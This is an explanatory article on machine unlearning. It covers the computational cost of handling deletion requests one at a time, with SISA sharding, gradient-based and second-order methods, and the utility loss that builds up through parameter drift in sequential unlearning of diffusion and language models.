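# The cost of unlearning training data one sample at a time, and the alternatives

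## What is machine unlearning, and why do deletion requests come one at a time?

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a machine-learning model without retraining the model from scratch. Researchers took it up mainly because privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) give people a right to demand that their personal data be erased. An organisation can easily delete this data from a database, but a model trained on the data also holds it in some altered form that is harder to remove. The field has since grown to cover copyrighted text, mislabelled or poisoned records, and hazardous knowledge.

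Much of the research deals with a single deletion. In practice, requests keep coming for as long as a model is in use, and the operator has to decide whether to process each one separately.

### Why deleting the record is not enough

A neural network consists of a fixed arrangement of simple calculations and a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what those calculations produce. Training begins with random weights. The training program takes a small group of examples, measures how wrong the model's outputs on them are (the loss), finds the direction in which the loss rises fastest (the gradient), and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. It repeats this many times. After training, the model runs using the weights and no longer needs the examples. The *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) describes the weights as a compressed representation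 of the training data. Erasing someone's row from the database does not change the weights, and training data can sometimes be recovered from the model. The report cites the recovery of accurate addresses and phone numbers from GPT-2, an early language model.

Deletion is fast for some kinds of model. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new case by looking up the most similar stored records, so deleting a record changes the model immediately. For linear regression, a formula can subtract one record's contribution. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) lists both among the few methods then known to allow fast deletion.

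Neural networks have no such formula, for reasons Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues explain in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). Each training step starts from the weights that all earlier steps produced, so once a record has shifted the weights, every later step implicitly depends on that shift. Subtracting the record's own step afterwards would not undo its influence, because the later steps would have been different without the record. Randomness adds to the difficulty. Two runs on identical data end with different weights, because the program shuffles the examples and parallel hardware introduces further variation.

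The remaining option is to retrain the model on everything except the deleted record. The record cannot influence the new model, which never trained on it, and Bourtoule and colleagues treat such a run as a kind of certificate for the person who requested the deletion. Researchers therefore judge every faster method against retraining. But *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lee, Mai and colleagues, 2025) reports that retraining the image generator Stable Diffusion v2 would take roughly 150,000 hours on a graphics processor, and no operator will do that for every deletion request.

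### What counts as success

The forget set is the data whose influence must be removed, and the retain set is the data that stays. Unlearning has two conflicting aims, utility and forgetting quality. Utility means the model should do everything else as well as before. Forgetting quality is how closely the model's behavior on the forget set matches its behavior on data it was never trained on.

Failure on the forget set is easily mistaken for good forgetting. A model that estimates ages from photographs will often guess a stranger's age correctly, so it may still get a person's age right after properly unlearning their photograph. Pushing the error higher goes beyond forgetting and can leak information, because conspicuously bad performance on a task can reveal that the model once learned it (Liu, Liu and Stone, 2022, *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning*).

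Because training is random, the comparison with retraining has to be between distributions of models, not between two sets of weights. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, report on a 2023 competition built around just such an age-estimating model, and they use a definition adapted from differential privacy, a theory of how much one person's data can alter a published result. Take any set R of possible models. An unlearning method is (ε, δ)-unlearning if

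Pr[retrained model is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model is in R] + δ,

and if the same holds with the two models swapped. With ε = 0.1, for instance, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most about 1.105, apart from the small allowance δ.

In exact unlearning, ε and δ are both zero, so the resulting model has the same distribution as a retrained one. For neural networks, the only known way to achieve this is to retrain the whole model or, if the operator has split the training data into shards and trained a sub-model on each, only the affected part. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights until the model behaves roughly as if it had been retrained, and for most such methods ε and δ are unknown. Certified unlearning is approximate unlearning with a proven bound on the difference from retraining.

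Where there is no proof that a model has unlearned the data, researchers have to measure it. The competition organisers trained many models with and without the forget set and checked how well an attacker could tell unlearned models from retrained ones. This takes too much computation for large language models, so *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a lighter test that many later experiments use. The researchers invented 200 authors, wrote 20 questions and answers about each with the help of GPT-4, and trained existing language models further on the whole set. The models then had to unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of these authors. For every question in the forget set, the researchers calculate the ratio between the probabilities the model gives to false answers and to a reworded true one. A statistical test then compares the distribution of these ratios with that of a reference model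 that never trained on the forget set. The test's p-value is the score for forgetting quality, and a value below 0.05 means the unlearned model is still recognisably different from the reference. A high value is weaker evidence of forgetting than it looks, because it means only that this one test found no difference.

Their utility score is the harmonic mean of nine measurements covering the remaining invented authors, real authors and general world knowledge. One measurement near zero therefore makes the whole score low.

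### Gradient ascent with a retain term

The simplest approximate method runs training backwards. Ordinary training moves the weights so that the loss on an example falls; gradient ascent moves them so that the loss on the forget set rises. Used alone this damages everything else as well, so researchers usually combine it with ordinary training on the retain set. The combined quantity to be minimised, which Maini and colleagues call gradient difference, is

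L_diff(w) = −L(S_F, w) + L(S_R, w),

where w stands for the weights, S_F for the forget set, S_R for the retain set and L for the average loss. For every example from the forget set, the program draws one at random from the retain set, then moves the weights up the loss on the one and down the loss on the other. This pairing keeps the work proportional to the size of the forget set, however large the retain set is.

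A language model's loss on an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to that answer. Ordinary training lowers this loss, which reaches its minimum of zero when the probability reaches one. The minus sign in L_diff makes training raise the loss on the forgotten answers instead, and that loss grows without limit as their probability approaches zero. The program can therefore always improve L_diff by making those answers even less likely. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) shows that weights and gradients inside the network can grow uncontrollably as a result. Several common variants try to prevent this. Negative preference optimisation replaces the ascent term with one that flattens out once the forgotten answers have become much less likely than they were in the original model. Other variants penalise the model for departing from its original predictions on the retain set. *UCD*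 (2025) proposes a different technique but still uses gradient ascent, gradient difference and negative preference optimisation as baselines.

Maini and colleagues found that gradient difference did better than gradient ascent alone, but all four methods they tried lowered utility, and some models produced gibberish after two passes through the forget set. When only two authors were removed, utility looked stable, but the statistical test still distinguished every unlearned model from the reference model. The models were small (Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5), and each unlearning run handled a single request. So some of the damage that later experiments report after a long series of requests is already there after one, and a fair test of sequential unlearning has to separate that initial damage from what later requests add.

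### Who asks, and when

Ginart and colleagues open their paper with an email one of them received from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million volunteers. In the email, the Biobank told researchers that some participants had withdrawn and that their data could no longer be used. Participants may withdraw at any time, and thousands of models have been trained on the data.

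Besides people exercising such rights, copyright holders and content moderators may request deletion at any point while a model is in service (Pan and Wang, 2026, *ICCU*). Operators may also want to remove poisoned data, wrong labels and outdated information (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *Machine Unlearning*). Priorities depend on who is asking. Li and colleagues consider some loss of performance acceptable in a privacy case, whereas an operator removing outdated data mainly wants the model to keep working well and can tolerate a few insignificant traces of that data.

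These people don't coordinate, so their requests arrive at different times. Lee and colleagues imagine a parent who asks an image generator's operator to remove violent content, and an artist who later asks for the removal of copyrighted work. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) notes that an operator short of computing power may also have to split one large deletion into several smaller ones.

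A deletion request can cover more than one record. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) models the stream of requests as a series of groups, each of which can be one record, everything from one user, or everything from an organisation. Most experiments also delete records in sets. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, for example, removes 400 of the question-and-answer pairs about invented authors in five rounds of 80. In this literature, "one at a time" therefore usually means one set at a time, and there is less evidence on long runs of single-record deletions than the phrase suggests.

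### Three ways to handle a stream

Suppose Ana withdraws from a medical dataset in January, Ben in March and Chloe in June. The operator of a model trained on the dataset has three options.

| | January: Ana | March: Ben | June: Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Start from the original weights, remove Ana | Start from January's model, remove Ben | Start from March's model, remove Chloe |
| Simultaneous | Start from the original weights, remove Ana | Start from the original weights, remove Ana and Ben | Start from the original weights, remove all three |
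| Batch | Wait | Wait | Start from the original weights, remove all three |

The goal in June is the same in every row. *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* (2026) defines it as a final model that approximates one retrained without any of the deleted data, not just without the latest item.

Sequential unlearning, which many authors call continual unlearning, does the least work per request, but each run starts from the previous model, including any errors in it. Simultaneous unlearning always starts from clean weights, but it must repeat all earlier removals. If the work in a run is proportional to the amount of data it removes, equal requests from Ana, Ben and Chloe take six units of work instead of three, and a hundred such requests take 5,050 instead of a hundred. Simultaneous unlearning is also legally awkward, because the operator can normally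 unlearn Ana's data again in June only if it has kept the records she asked it to delete in January.

Batch unlearning ends with the same run as simultaneous unlearning but skips the two earlier runs. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) calls this "lazy-unlearning". Ana's data keeps influencing the model for five months, however, which a legal deadline may not permit. The batches also still form a sequence. When the next one is full in December, the operator must again choose between starting from June's model and starting from the original weights. Pan and Wang consider it impractical to update a model for every request, and they treat the stream as a sequence of periodic rounds, each with several requests. Seen this way, batch and sequential unlearning differ mostly in how many requests they handle at each step.

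Experiments often include independent unlearning as a comparison, though no operator would deploy it. Each request starts from the original weights and removes only its own data, so the results show the effect of a deletion with no others before it.

### The case against going sample by sample

In section 8.4 of their survey, Li and colleagues argue that existing algorithms fall short of what users need because they concentrate on removing samples or whole classes. A credit-scoring service, for example, may have to unlearn a feature, such as applicants' marital status or religious beliefs, to prevent bias. An AI tutor may have to unlearn the teaching strategies it developed for a student after that student finishes the course. In both situations, they write, "sequentially unlearning the samples is inadvisable", because it takes a lot of computation and may reduce utility. They conclude that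 unlearning at the level of features or tasks is essential.

In this passage, Li and colleagues cite earlier work by Alexander Warnecke and colleagues on features and by Liu, Liu and Stone on tasks, but give no figures for computation or lost utility in either setting. Their examples are also odd choices for an argument about sequences, because the operator knows the whole forget set from the start and doesn't have to remove records one at a time. Every credit applicant has a marital status, so removing that feature sample by sample would mean going through the entire training set, and the student's records are all due for deletion on the same day. The Biobank's volunteers withdraw on different dates and need not share a feature or task that the operator could remove instead, so the advice could be right for credit scoring and tutoring but of little use to the Biobank.

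Li and colleagues' sentence makes three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that handling samples in sequence takes more computation than the alternatives. The second is that it does more harm to the model's utility. Testing this requires removing the same data both in sequence and in a single run, since otherwise an experiment shows only that deleting more data does more harm. The third is that removing a feature or a task works better. To work better, it must also give people the deletion they requested, and a model without a marital-status column may still be heavily influenced by each applicant's record. Li and colleagues do not consider batching in this passage, although it is the most obvious alternative for requests that share only their timing.

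## How much computation does each deletion take?

Li and colleagues' first claim was that unlearning samples one at a time takes more computation than the alternatives. Whether that is true depends on how much work a method repeats for each deletion request, and full retraining repeats all of it.

Suppose a model is trained on N records, and K people ask one after another to have one record each deleted. If the operator retrains after every request, each epoch (one pass through the training data) covers N − 1 records the first time, N − 2 the second, and so on. Over all K retrainings, this adds up to KN − K(K + 1)/2 records per epoch, or roughly KN. With a million records and 100 requests, the total is about 100 million. If the operator instead waits for all 100 requests and retrains once, each epoch covers only 999,900 records.

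Counting records is a reasonable substitute for measuring training time. Bourtoule and colleagues trained networks on increasing fractions of two datasets, five times each, and found that training time grew in proportion to the number of records.

### SISA: retraining only one part

The same team proposed a cheaper form of exact unlearning called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. An operator has to adopt it before training the model, because it changes how the model learns in the first place:

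1. The operator divides the training data at random into S shards of equal size, with each record in exactly one shard.
2. The operator trains a separate sub-model on each shard. The sub-models never exchange gradients, so a record can influence only one of them.
3. Within a shard, the data comes in R slices. The sub-model trains on the first slice, then on the first two together, then on the first three, until it has the whole shard. Before adding a slice, the program saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the current weights.
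4. To answer a query, the operator runs all S sub-models and takes a majority vote.

When a deletion request arrives, the operator looks up the record's shard and slice, loads the last checkpoint saved before that slice was added, and retrains the shard's sub-model from there without the record. The other sub-models don't change because their training data did not include the record.

### One by one or in a batch

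With 20 shards, a single deletion request takes about a twentieth of the computation of a full retraining, even without slicing. For a series of requests, the total computation depends on whether the operator handles them separately.

Take separate handling first. When request number i arrives, each of the i − 1 earlier requests had a 1-in-S chance of removing a record from the same shard. The shard has therefore lost (i − 1)/S records on average, and the operator retrains on N/S − (i − 1)/S − 1. Adding this up over K requests gives the expected total:

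E[C] = (N/S + 1/(2S) − 1)K − K²/(2S).

As long as K is small compared with N, this is close to KN/S.

If the operator collects the K requests and handles them together, each affected sub-model needs retraining only once. A given shard escapes all K requests with probability (1 − 1/S)^K, so the affected shards hold N(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) records on average. K of those are the deleted ones, which leaves

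E[C] = N(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K.

For a million records and 20 shards, the formulas give the following numbers of records to retrain on per epoch:

| | 10 requests | 20 requests | 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining after every request | 10 million | 20 million | 100 million |
| SISA, one request at a time | 500,000 | 1 million | 5 million |
| SISA, one batch | 401,000 | 641,000 | 994,000 |
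| Full retraining, once at the end | 999,990 | 999,980 | 999,900 |

Batching saves the most computation when there are many requests, cutting SISA's total by a fifth for 10 requests and by four fifths for 100. But in the batch of 100, SISA retrains on almost as many records as an ordinary model would, so the operator gains almost nothing from sharding the data. If the operator instead handles requests one at a time, SISA has used as much computation as one full retraining by the twentieth request. An operator who could have waited that long would have done as well with an unsharded model. SISA is therefore most useful when requests are few or the operator cannot wait.

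Bourtoule and colleagues also approximate the amount of retraining for a batch of K requests as N(1 − exp(−K/τ)), where τ = −1/ln(1 − 1/S). This version appears in one of the paper's appendices. The paper also prints the formula without the minus sign in the exponent, which makes the result negative. With 20 shards, τ is about 19.5, so a batch of 20 requests means retraining on nearly two thirds of the data, and a batch of 60 on about 95%. This is consistent with the team's experiments, in which SISA was no faster than full retraining once a batch contained more than about 3S requests.

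Their measured speed-ups show the same decline. They compared SISA, using 20 shards and 50 slices, with full retraining on batches of requests amounting to 0.003% of each dataset. SISA was 4.63 times faster for 8 requests on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. For 39 requests on ImageNet, which contains 1.28 million labelled photographs, it was only 1.36 times faster. By the batch formula, sharding alone should give speed-ups of about 3.0, 1.7 and 1.2. Slicing presumably accounts for most of the rest.

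### When requests reach every shard

Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, worked out how quickly sharding stops helping. If n changed records fall on S shards at random, the probability that every shard contains at least one of them is

P = 1 − Σ (−1)^(i+1) × C(S, i) × (1 − i/S)^n, summed over i from 1 to S,

where C(S, i) is the number of ways to choose i shards out of S. With 20 shards, P reaches about 99% at 150 records. The size of the dataset does not appear in the formula, so 150 records have the same effect whether the operator holds ten thousand or ten billion.

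This weakens one argument for SISA. Bourtoule and colleagues concede that it saves time only when requests cover a tiny fraction of the data, but they cite figures from Google suggesting that real requests are even rarer, around one per million records. At that rate, a dataset of a billion records would receive a thousand requests, and a single batch of that size would almost certainly affect all 20 shards.

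A single deletion request can also eliminate SISA's speed advantage. Warnecke and colleagues inserted an invented telephone number into the text of *Alice in Wonderland*, repeating it so that it affected between 200 and 2,000 training points, and trained a small language model on the result. Because SISA places data in shards at random, removing the number meant retraining every shard, which was no faster than starting again. An operator who knows which records belong together can put them in the same shard, and later modular designs build on that idea.

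Bourtoule and colleagues tried a related method for operators who can predict who will request deletion. It sorts records by the probability of a deletion request and fills each shard until it reaches a fixed expected number of requests. The shards that hold people likely to request deletion are therefore small, so each of their requests means retraining on few records. In a simulation with three imaginary countries whose residents requested deletion at different rates, the method reduced the expected amount of retraining, but accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 95.7% for random shards. The researchers also warn that the method could be unfair, because people whom a model treats badly may be especially likely to request deletion, and grouping their data could make the model's predictions about them worse.

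### What SISA costs in accuracy and running expenses

Each sub-model sees only a fraction of the data, and voting doesn't fully make up for that. On the simple tasks that Bourtoule and colleagues tested (MNIST handwritten digits, Purchase and SVHN), accuracy fell by more than five percentage points once they used more than 20 shards. With 20 shards, accuracy on Purchase and SVHN fell by less than two points.

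SISA lost much more accuracy on ImageNet. An ordinary model had the right label among its five best guesses for 92.87% of the images, and SISA's score was 16.14 points lower on average. The paper's introduction reports a loss of 19.45 points for the run with 39 requests. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so dividing it into 20 shards leaves each sub-model with few examples per category. Averaging the sub-models' full predictions instead of counting votes reduced the average loss to 11.77 points.

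Starting from a model already trained on public data helps more. The team adapted a network trained on ImageNet to CIFAR-100, a smaller image collection, using ten shards. Accuracy then fell by less than one point when counting the model's top five guesses, and by about four points when counting only its first. But only the data used for the adaptation can be deleted this way. Deleting anything from the public data would still require retraining the underlying network.

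Voting works poorly for some kinds of output. In the telephone-number experiment, each sub-model wrote a continuation of the text, and voting gave inaccurate predictions. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2023), in *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases*, found a similar weakness in networks that estimate how many rows a database query will return. After a deletion, the SISA version had an average relative error of 48.43, compared with 16.87 for ordinary retraining. They attribute this partly to sub-models doing well on their own portion of the table but poorly on wider ranges. SISA's initial training was also roughly 10% to 30% slower than ordinary training.

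Slicing, in contrast, did not reduce accuracy as long as the team adjusted the number of epochs, but it saves only a limited amount of computation. Later stages of training take longer because they cover more slices, and a deletion usually forces the operator to repeat those stages. For a record in a random one of R slices, the expected share of the work to redo is 2/3 + 1/(3R). The average speedup for a single request is therefore 1.49-fold with 50 slices and cannot exceed 1.5-fold with any number of slices. The speedup is smaller for a batch of requests, because retraining has to start from the earliest slice that any of them affects.

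The checkpoints need storage, but this is a smaller expense than running the sub-models. Twenty shards with 50 slices each produce 1,000 checkpoints. If each sub-model had seven billion two-byte weights, the checkpoints would fill 14 terabytes and cost about $320 a month to store at the Amazon price that the paper quotes. Every query has to pass through all 20 sub-models, so if each is as large as the single model they replace, answering takes about 20 times as much computation. The retraining formulas do not include this extra computation, which for a busy service could easily exceed what SISA saves on deletions.

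### What an approximate update costs

Approximate methods adjust the finished weights using gradients. Computing the gradient for one record takes time proportional to p, the number of weights. Gradient difference, described earlier, pairs every forgotten record with one from the retain set, so each pass needs two gradients per deleted record. If every run makes the same number of passes, a hundred requests to delete one record each need as many gradients as one request to delete a hundred records. Li and colleagues' first claim is then wrong for methods like this, though it is right for methods that do a fixed amount of work per request, however little data the request covers.

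Fine-tuning on the retain set is the plainest example. It continues ordinary training on the remaining data in the hope that the deleted records fade. One pass takes almost N gradients even if only one record has gone, and the method is faster than retraining only because it makes fewer passes. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) reports running times on a single RTX 3090 graphics card:

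| Method | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Full retraining | 70.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 12.4 |
| SCRUB, which pushes the model away from its old predictions on the forget set and holds it to them elsewhere | 9.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 5.4 |
| SSD, which dampens the weights most important to the forget set | 2.5 |

These savings disappear as requests add up. Six fine-tuning runs take longer than one full retraining, as do eight runs of SCRUB or 13 of gradient ascent. The gradient ascent figure applies only to requests of similar size, because the method is quicker on a smaller forget set. Kurmanji and colleagues measured smaller speedups on some of their database models. Fine-tuning was between 1.8 and 29 times faster than retraining, and SCRUB between 1.4 and 6.2 times faster. At 1.4 times faster, two SCRUB runs take longer than retraining once to handle both requests.

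Some newer methods for language models use most of their computation on the retain set to limit damage. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) alternates between repair and forgetting. Before each forgetting step, it takes several repair steps, m in total, each of which trains the model on a batch of retained data. It then computes one update from a batch of data to be forgotten and a fresh batch of retained data. Each round therefore uses m + 2 batches, only one of which contains data to be deleted. The run ends when the forgetting loss has nearly stopped changing or when it reaches a set maximum number of steps.

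BLADE trains only adapters, which are small matrices added to the frozen original weights. For a seven-billion-parameter model, the adapters amount to about 0.2% of the model's parameters. This saves memory, but each batch still requires running the whole model.

Other methods replace the many small steps with one calculated jump. Warnecke and colleagues' second-order update, applied to the deletion of whole records, is

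w_new = w + H⁻¹ × Σ ∇ℓ(z, w), summed over every record z in the forget set,

where ∇ℓ(z, w) is the gradient of the loss on record z. H is the Hessian, a p × p table that describes how the gradient of the total loss changes as each weight changes. Multiplying by its inverse converts the deleted records' gradients into an estimate of how far the weights would have moved had those records been absent. The first-order version replaces H⁻¹ with a small constant, which makes it a single step of gradient ascent.

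Forming and inverting the Hessian takes time of order np² + p³ for n training records and p weights, and storing it takes space of order p². This was feasible for Warnecke and colleagues' malware detector, which had about 2,000 weights. Removing 100 features from it took 0.63 seconds with the second-order update and 0.02 seconds with the first-order one. Retraining took 6.82 seconds, and SISA with five shards took 1.51 seconds.

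For a language model with seven billion weights, the table would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries and take up 200 million terabytes at four bytes per entry. Large models therefore need an approximation that doesn't require building the full table. With one such approximation, the second-order update took less than 30 seconds on a recurrent network of 3.3 million weights.

Inverting the Hessian took about 90% of the second-order update's running time on the malware detector. An operator can invert it once and store the result, so that each later request needs only its own gradients and one matrix multiplication. However, the stored inverse is based on the original model and data, so it becomes less accurate as deletions accumulate. The operator can then either recompute it or accept a larger error.

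*An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) describes a distinction by Neel and colleagues between strong and weak unlearning methods. A method is strong if the time for the i-th request grows at most logarithmically with i while accuracy stays within a fixed bound, and weak if the time grows polynomially. A fast first deletion therefore doesn't mean the hundredth will be fast, and a table of running times for a single request can't show whether a method is strong or weak.

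How fast unlearning has to be depends on how the operator would otherwise handle deletions. For *ERASE*, Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter (2026) interviewed senior team leaders at European companies whose recommender systems serve millions of users. These companies act on deletions only at the next weekly or monthly retraining, which can take up to a day. *ERASE* concludes that unlearning would need to be about a thousand times faster than retraining to be worth deploying. That would cut a day-long retraining to about a minute and a half, whereas SISA with 20 shards would cut it to 72 minutes, or about 48 with slicing.

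They then tested seven approximate methods on streams of small requests, many of them to delete one user's interactions with sensitive products such as alcohol. Most methods were too slow or did not match retraining closely enough. The thousandfold target is a judgement based on interviews, and a company with a month to comply could accept much less.

### Running times for language models

One unlearning task on a language model can take up to 40 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, according to *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025). The slowest method was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another and needs a second, reference copy of the model. The paper's own method, which edits weights with matrix operations instead of training, took 21 seconds. These times exclude the work of assembling the forget set, which the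 paper describes as considerable for the conventional methods.

*Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (2026) reports unlearning times for a model that handles both images and text. On four RTX 4090 cards, each epoch takes 55 to 61 minutes when the method adjusts the full model and 22.4 minutes when it adjusts only the part that processes images.

The measurements use hardware, models and forget sets that differ too much to rank the methods, but those that train the model appear to take from under an hour to several hours of processor time per request. The total is higher if the operator has to try several settings. For example, the operator must tune the step size in Warnecke and colleagues' first-order update by checking whether the data is gone.

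These amounts of computation are still small compared with retraining a large generative model. At four processor-hours per request, an operator could handle about 37,000 requests before using up the 150,000 hours that Lee and colleagues estimate for retraining Stable Diffusion v2 once. The comparison mixes different kinds of model, but the gap is large enough that the conclusion still holds. For the small classifiers above, a handful of requests takes as much computation as a full retraining, but for large generative models the main objection to sequential unlearning has to be the damage it does.

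*CURaTE* (Bae, Lee and Yang, 2026) avoids nearly all of the computation by leaving the model unchanged. The system stores a numerical summary of each deletion request, compares every incoming prompt with the stored summaries, and returns a refusal if one is similar enough. Once the model is in service, each new deletion request requires only computing and storing its summary. This approach, which the paper calls behavioural unlearning, can stop a model from repeating someone's address. But the deleted data still influences the weights, and anyone who obtains them can run the model without the filter.

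## Why does a model get worse with each further deletion?

Removing twelve things from a model usually damages it more than removing one, whatever the procedure, so Lee and colleagues compared removing the same styles or objects from an image generator in sequence and in a single run. The sequence did far more damage, which they attribute to parameter drift, the distance between the current weights and the original trained ones. *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different mechanism, in which successive requests push the weights along the same directions. Its experiments also show a different kind of failure, in which the model keeps working but stops forgetting.

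### Removing twelve styles or twelve objects

Stable Diffusion turns a text prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and gradually removing it over many steps. Lee and colleagues used a version from the UnlearnCanvas benchmark that had been trained further to draw 20 kinds of object in 60 artistic styles. The benchmark also supplies classifiers that recognise the style and the object in a picture. Before any unlearning, these classifiers find the requested concept in more than 98% of the model's pictures.

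The team removed 12 randomly chosen styles, one per request, and in a separate experiment 12 objects such as bears and birds. Another 12 styles and eight objects never came up for removal, and the team used these to measure what the model retained. After each request the model drew new pictures from prompts that paired an object with a style, 40 for each removed style or 60 for each removed object. The classifiers then gave three scores:

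- Unlearning accuracy is the share of pictures in which the classifier no longer finds the removed concept.
- In-domain retention is the accuracy on other concepts of the same type, for example the remaining styles after the removal of a style.
- Cross-domain retention is the accuracy on the other type, for example objects after the removal of a style.

They tested two unlearning methods: Concept Ablation, which trains the model to treat a prompt for the unwanted concept like a prompt for a harmless substitute, and EraseDiff, which is newer and builds on it. Both did well on the first request. As more requests came in, unlearning accuracy stayed high but both kinds of retention fell steeply, and after 12 removals the model no longer drew anything meaningful. By then the high unlearning accuracy means little, because a model that can't draw anything recognisable can't draw the removed concepts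 either.

Simultaneous unlearning, which restarts from the original weights for every request, preserved much more. Lee and colleagues report that it better protects cross-domain knowledge in particular, such as the ability to draw objects after styles are removed. Both procedures removed the same concepts with the same method, so the amount of deletion cannot explain the difference.

George, Murata and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, measured a similar decline on Stable Diffusion v1.5. They removed ten concepts in sequence, including Pikachu, Brad Pitt, apples and Van Gogh's style, and averaged the results over five random orders. Another AI model judged the pictures. These are the scores for Concept Ablation:

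| | 1 removal | 5 removals | 10 removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning accuracy | 95% | 89% | 90% |
| Accuracy on related concepts | 73% | 58% | 34% |
| Accuracy on unrelated concepts | 84% | 64% | 34% |

The original model scored 89% on unrelated concepts. The first removal with Concept Ablation lowered that score by about five points, and the next nine lowered it by another 50. Concept Ablation still held up best of the nine methods in the comparison that were designed for a single request. The other eight scored between 0% and 23% on unrelated concepts after ten removals. George and colleagues did not test removing all ten concepts at once, so only the experiment by Lee and colleagues separates the effect of deleting in sequence from the effect of deleting more.

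### How far the weights move

To find out why the two procedures differ, Lee and colleagues measured parameter drift, the square root of the summed squared changes in the weights, after each request. After one request, drift was about equal under sequential and simultaneous unlearning. With further requests, it grew sharply under sequential unlearning but hardly at all under simultaneous unlearning, even though each simultaneous run removed more concepts than the last. Removing each concept independently from the original model caused about as much drift as simultaneous unlearning.

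Evidently, some model close to the original lacks all the unwanted concepts, and a run that starts from the original weights reaches it. In a sequential run, the loss covers only the newest concept, so nothing pulls the weights back towards their original values.

This first comparison had a weakness. Sequential unlearning used the fixed number of training steps that the methods' inventors recommend, while simultaneous unlearning stopped as soon as it reached 99% unlearning accuracy on a validation set. Sequential unlearning might have drifted further only because it trained for longer. The team therefore repeated the experiment with the same stopping rule for both, checking accuracy every 100 steps:

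| Concepts removed | Sequential steps so far | Steps in the simultaneous run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 300 |
| 2 | 700 | 400 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 800 |
| 4 | 1,300 | 700 |
| 5 | 1,900 | 1,300 |
| 6 | 2,100 | 2,100 |

At six concepts, both models had taken 2,100 steps from the original weights, but the sequentially unlearned model had moved much further from them. This last row is the only matched comparison, because sequential unlearning had taken more steps in all the others. The comparison covers one method, Concept Ablation, and half the length of the main experiment. Within those limits, it rules out longer training as the reason for the drift.

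The table also shows how many extra steps it takes to avoid drift. The simultaneous column must count each run separately, since a running total could not fall from 800 to 700. An operator who answered all six requests as they arrived would therefore need 5,600 steps with simultaneous unlearning, compared with 2,100 with sequential unlearning.

### Why distance can mean damage

Lee and colleagues support the link between drift and lost utility with a standard approximation from calculus. Let w₀ be the original weights, w the weights after unlearning, and L the loss on the concepts that the model should retain. Near w₀, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

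L(w) − L(w₀) ≈ ∇L · (w − w₀) + ½ (w − w₀)ᵀ H (w − w₀),

where ∇L is the gradient of L at w₀ and H is the Hessian described earlier. The first term depends on how steep the loss is at the original weights, and the second on how sharply it curves. Neither term can exceed the product of the sizes of its parts (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), which gives the bound

|L(w) − L(w₀)| ≤ ‖∇L‖ · D + ½ ‖H‖ · D²,

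where D = ‖w − w₀‖ is the parameter drift. If D is small, the model cannot have lost much.

Training ends near a low point of the loss, where the gradient is close to zero, so the D² term soon dominates. Doubling the drift D then quadruples the damage that the bound allows. Drift depends on the directions in which requests move the weights as well as on the number of requests. If 12 requests each move the weights by one unit in the same direction, D is 12 and D² is 144, but if the moves are all at right angles to one another, D is only about 3.5 and D² is 12.

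The team also estimated the curvature by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the gradient changed. It was about 0.004 for the smallest noise and 0.027 for the largest. The loss is nearly flat around the original weights and curves more strongly further out, so a further change to the weights does more harm to a model that has already drifted.

The bound has two limitations as an explanation of the collapse. It leaves out the higher-order terms of the expansion, which matter most when drift is large, as it is during the collapse. It is also only an upper limit, so the weights can move far in some directions without affecting the retained concepts. Random noise reveals little about the directions that matter, because unlearning moves the weights in directions that change what the model draws.

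A further experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests why the decline looks like a collapse. They moved the weights in small steps along the straight line from the original model to an unlearned one. For much of the way, the classifier recognised the unwanted concept in nearly all the pictures. Then its accuracy dropped abruptly to zero, at a point that differed between concepts. If retained concepts have similar thresholds, a model's weights could drift over several deletion requests with little visible harm, and then the model could lose many abilities in quick succession.

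### Why related concepts suffer most

When Lee and colleagues removed the style "Abstractionism", the model also got worse at other styles, especially those whose names were close to "Abstractionism" in its numerical representation of text. But this distance alone does not explain which abilities disappear.

They trace this to cross-attention, the part of the network that connects the prompt to the picture. Each word in the prompt enters as a list of numbers, E. Two tables of weights, W_K and W_V, convert it into a key, W_K·E, and a value, W_V·E, which the image-drawing part of the network looks up at each step. To unlearn a concept, training changes the two tables until the concept's name no longer leads to its old key and value. But every word uses the same tables, and two words with similar lists of numbers get similar keys and values from any such table, so a change large enough to misdirect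 one will shift the other too. The team found that keys and values did change more for words closer to the removed concept.

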